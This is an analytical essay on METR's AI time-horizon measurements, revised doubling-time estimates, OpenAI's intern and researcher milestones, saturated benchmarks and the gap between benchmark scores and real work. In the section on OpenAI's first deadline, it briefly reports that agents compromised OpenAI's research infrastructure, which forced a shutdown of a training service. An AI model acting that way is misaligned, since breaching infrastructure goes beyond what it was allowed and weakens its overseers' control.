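METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model equipped with tools, and runs each task six times. The tasks have clear criteria for success, so a program can score the results.

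METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If h is the length of a task and H is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b),

where b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When h equals H, the chance is one half. If b is 1, for example, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

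The horizon describes task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The agent's success varies more from task to task than a smooth curve suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, because somebody who already knew the project would be quicker.

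### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which implies growth of about 10-fold a year instead of about 3.3-fold.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
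|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The two middle rows differ because METR changed the test. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of long ones from 14 to 31. The new tasks, which METR (2026) thought probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, raised the estimated yearly growth from 10-fold to 17-fold. The November update also added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the table can't show whether the pace since 2024 has been steady.

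The drop from a seven-month doubling time is too large to be explained by the tasks alone. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months, they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months.

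Errors in the human times don't explain it either. A blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too high by the same factor k, then

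log(kH) = log k + log H,

so the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task. This could happen if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

The time-horizon scale has a problem that affects the earlier years more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster while models were passing through the range below 30 minutes, which the best ones had left by March 2025.

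### A graph that nobody had to follow

If AI companies had been adjusting their effort to keep to the seven-month trend, it shouldn't have become so much steeper. A race to beat the trend probably didn't start the speedup either, because the speedup seems to have begun before METR published the trend in March 2025. METR noted at the time that growth might have sped up in 2024. Chipmakers did race past the dates in their roadmap to get ahead of one another, but they had written those dates themselves and knew them in advance.

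There are also technical explanations. Epoch AI compared several possible curves on four measures of AI capability, including the time horizon, and found strong evidence that progress on three of the measures had accelerated. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. More recently, AI may have sped up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. The plausible range was 1.3 to three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much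 of this.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the graph widely, and that one forecasting group called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. In a guide to building AI-native engineering teams, OpenAI cited the seven-month doubling and advised engineering managers to start reorganising. This advice resembles Intel's habit of selling future chips. It could persuade customers to prepare for better models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI sets its research budget by METR's doubling time.

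OpenAI measures its own agents partly by human working time. It groups the tasks its researchers give them by how long a person would take, and it described its first dated research goal partly in the same terms. So companies may be using METR's unit without treating the growth rate in its graph as a target. The graph would also be an awkward guide for day-to-day work, since METR usually needs at least a week or two to test a model, doesn't test every model, and publishes results only for models that are already public.

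### OpenAI's intern and researcher

The closest thing AI research has to a roadmap milestone is a pair of dates from OpenAI. On a company livestream in autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction". Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 OpenAI had made such a researcher its main aim for the next few years, and was bringing together its work on reasoning models, agents and the inner workings of models. Moore's forecast had similarly become an instruction to his own laboratory.

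In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

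*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. These figures don't contradict the announcement, since human interns need help too, but it's hard to say what result would have contradicted it. By contrast, when Sematech promised a 0.35-micrometre process by 1993, it had to print features of that size, which other engineers could measure.

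The second goal is even looser. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Time horizons don't help much in judging whether March 2028 is realistic. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach about 590 hours (15 working weeks) by then if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about 130 hours (just over three working weeks) if it doubled every seven months. OpenAI hasn't said which would be enough, and a longer horizon on coding tasks wouldn't show that a system can choose a good research question.

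OpenAI's first deadline was set for September. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training because its agents had compromised the research infrastructure. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. These pauses are some evidence that OpenAI did not put its schedule first, though the goal may have been close enough, or vague enough, that they didn't threaten the deadline.

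In August OpenAI also restricted work on its new Astra model. In the training workloads it analysed, the computing allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models got 17% more, which offset about 85% of the loss. OpenAI's explanation is that computers are valuable, so researchers found other uses for them. The shift could also be read as the company redirecting its effort to stay on schedule, but OpenAI's explanation is simpler.

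The dates seem to matter mostly inside OpenAI. They help it decide which research to combine, but they don't come with a list of the chips, memory or power that suppliers would have to provide by March 2028. Rivals may take them as a warning of where OpenAI hopes to be. But Anthropic is already using AI to speed up its research, and would have good reason to do so without OpenAI's dates.

When OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, Pachocki called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, but OpenAI kept its 2028 date. The chip roadmap's planners had a similar problem when they proposed a slower cycle, because each company doubted that the others would keep to it.

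### Scores that run out

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which makes them poor long-term targets. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, with research-level ones in Tier 4. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer usefully separate the best models.

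The score doubled more than four times in 14 months, or about once every 3.3 months, but it can't double again because it is already close to 100%. A company could instead track the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of problems solved. The odds rose from about 1/19 to 41, a 770-fold increase, and they have no upper limit. But when the score is close to 100%, the odds depend on a few problems, some of which may contain mistakes, and they become infinite once a model solves every problem.

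Harder tests soon replace the old ones. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests models on 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on an easier test, solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Because the tests differ in difficulty, anyone drawing a ten-year trend line through their scores would have to decide how much harder each test was than the last.

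Time horizons have no such ceiling in principle, since a task can always be longer, but METR has a limited set of tasks to measure them with. METR (2026) reported early in the year that even its enlarged set was nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If models complete almost every task in the set, METR can't tell at what task length their success rate would fall to one half.

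Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them first so that METR can time them. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt a task that takes a month, or about 160 hours, that one task would cost $48,000, and a reliable estimate of a model's time horizon needs many tasks. The cost of timing each new task rises in proportion to the horizon, so if horizons grow tenfold a year, the cost will too, unless METR relies more on estimated task lengths.

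### Training towards a test

A company can also raise its benchmark scores faster than it improves its models in general. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to success. It has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to appear or hard to define. Benchmark designers prefer checkable tasks for the same reason, so training and testing favour the same kinds of work even if no company copies a question or sets out to make its model look better.

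For example, suppose a job consists of 100 tasks, and a test covers only the 20 that a computer can check. After a company trains its model on similar exercises, the model's success rate rises from 40% to 80% on those 20 tasks, and from 40% to 45% on the other 80. The test score has doubled, but success on the whole job has risen only from 40% to 52% (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 45).

Comparisons also show large gaps between test scores and useful work. SWE-bench is a widely used test built from real software repairs. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed it, because the code was poor or broke a project's conventions. On that basis, a model that scores 60% would produce an acceptable repair about 30% of the time.

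METR (2025) studied the same problem with 18 tasks from two large software libraries. The tasks had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole than they did on automatic tests. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its index of general capability, on its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

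The largest estimate of the gap between benchmarks and real work comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The benchmark figures are also estimates, since part of the comparison depends on converting scores from Epoch AI's index into time horizons. A rough comparison at 50% success gives a smaller gap. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

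None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training models on checkable exercises. A researcher's request may be vague, depend on things the agent hasn't been told, or be impossible, and METR avoids all three when it writes a task. These differences would leave a gap between performance on METR's tasks and on researchers' requests even if no company had trained a model on such exercises.

A growing gap would be better evidence, and Naam finds one. OpenAI's other figures are less clear. Between March and October, unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, so the odds rose by a factor of about 2.9. If b is 1 in METR's curve, the horizon grew by the same factor in those seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. That is slightly slower than METR's 3.6 months, but it depends on the assumed value of b. Researchers also gave agents more ambitious work as the year went on,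 which would have held down the success rate. Agents may be improving at real work nearly as fast as on the benchmark, but from a much lower starting point, with unreliability on short tasks keeping Naam's 80% figure down.

### What made components a better target

Chipmakers could also make their own record look better, as with Moore's choice of data points or the memory Intel added to its Celeron. But a rival could open the Celeron and count the extra transistors, whereas a time horizon depends on which people METR hires, which tasks it chooses and which tools it gives the agent.

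Component counts also have equal units, so a chip with two million components has twice as many as a chip with one million. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. An extra point on a benchmark, or another doubling of a time horizon, can be a large improvement at one level and a small one at another. Without equal steps, a straight trend line may reflect how METR built its scale as much as the pace of research, and nobody can say exactly what a company would have to do to keep progress steady.

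Most importantly, chip engineers could turn a target number of components into technical requirements for other companies. A memory chip with four times as many cells required finer lines, so a toolmaker could start designing a machine to print them. A memory maker can't work out how many chips to make from a target such as a 600-hour time horizon or an automated researcher by March 2028. When AI companies need suppliers to be ready by a certain date, they order chips and gigawatts of power.
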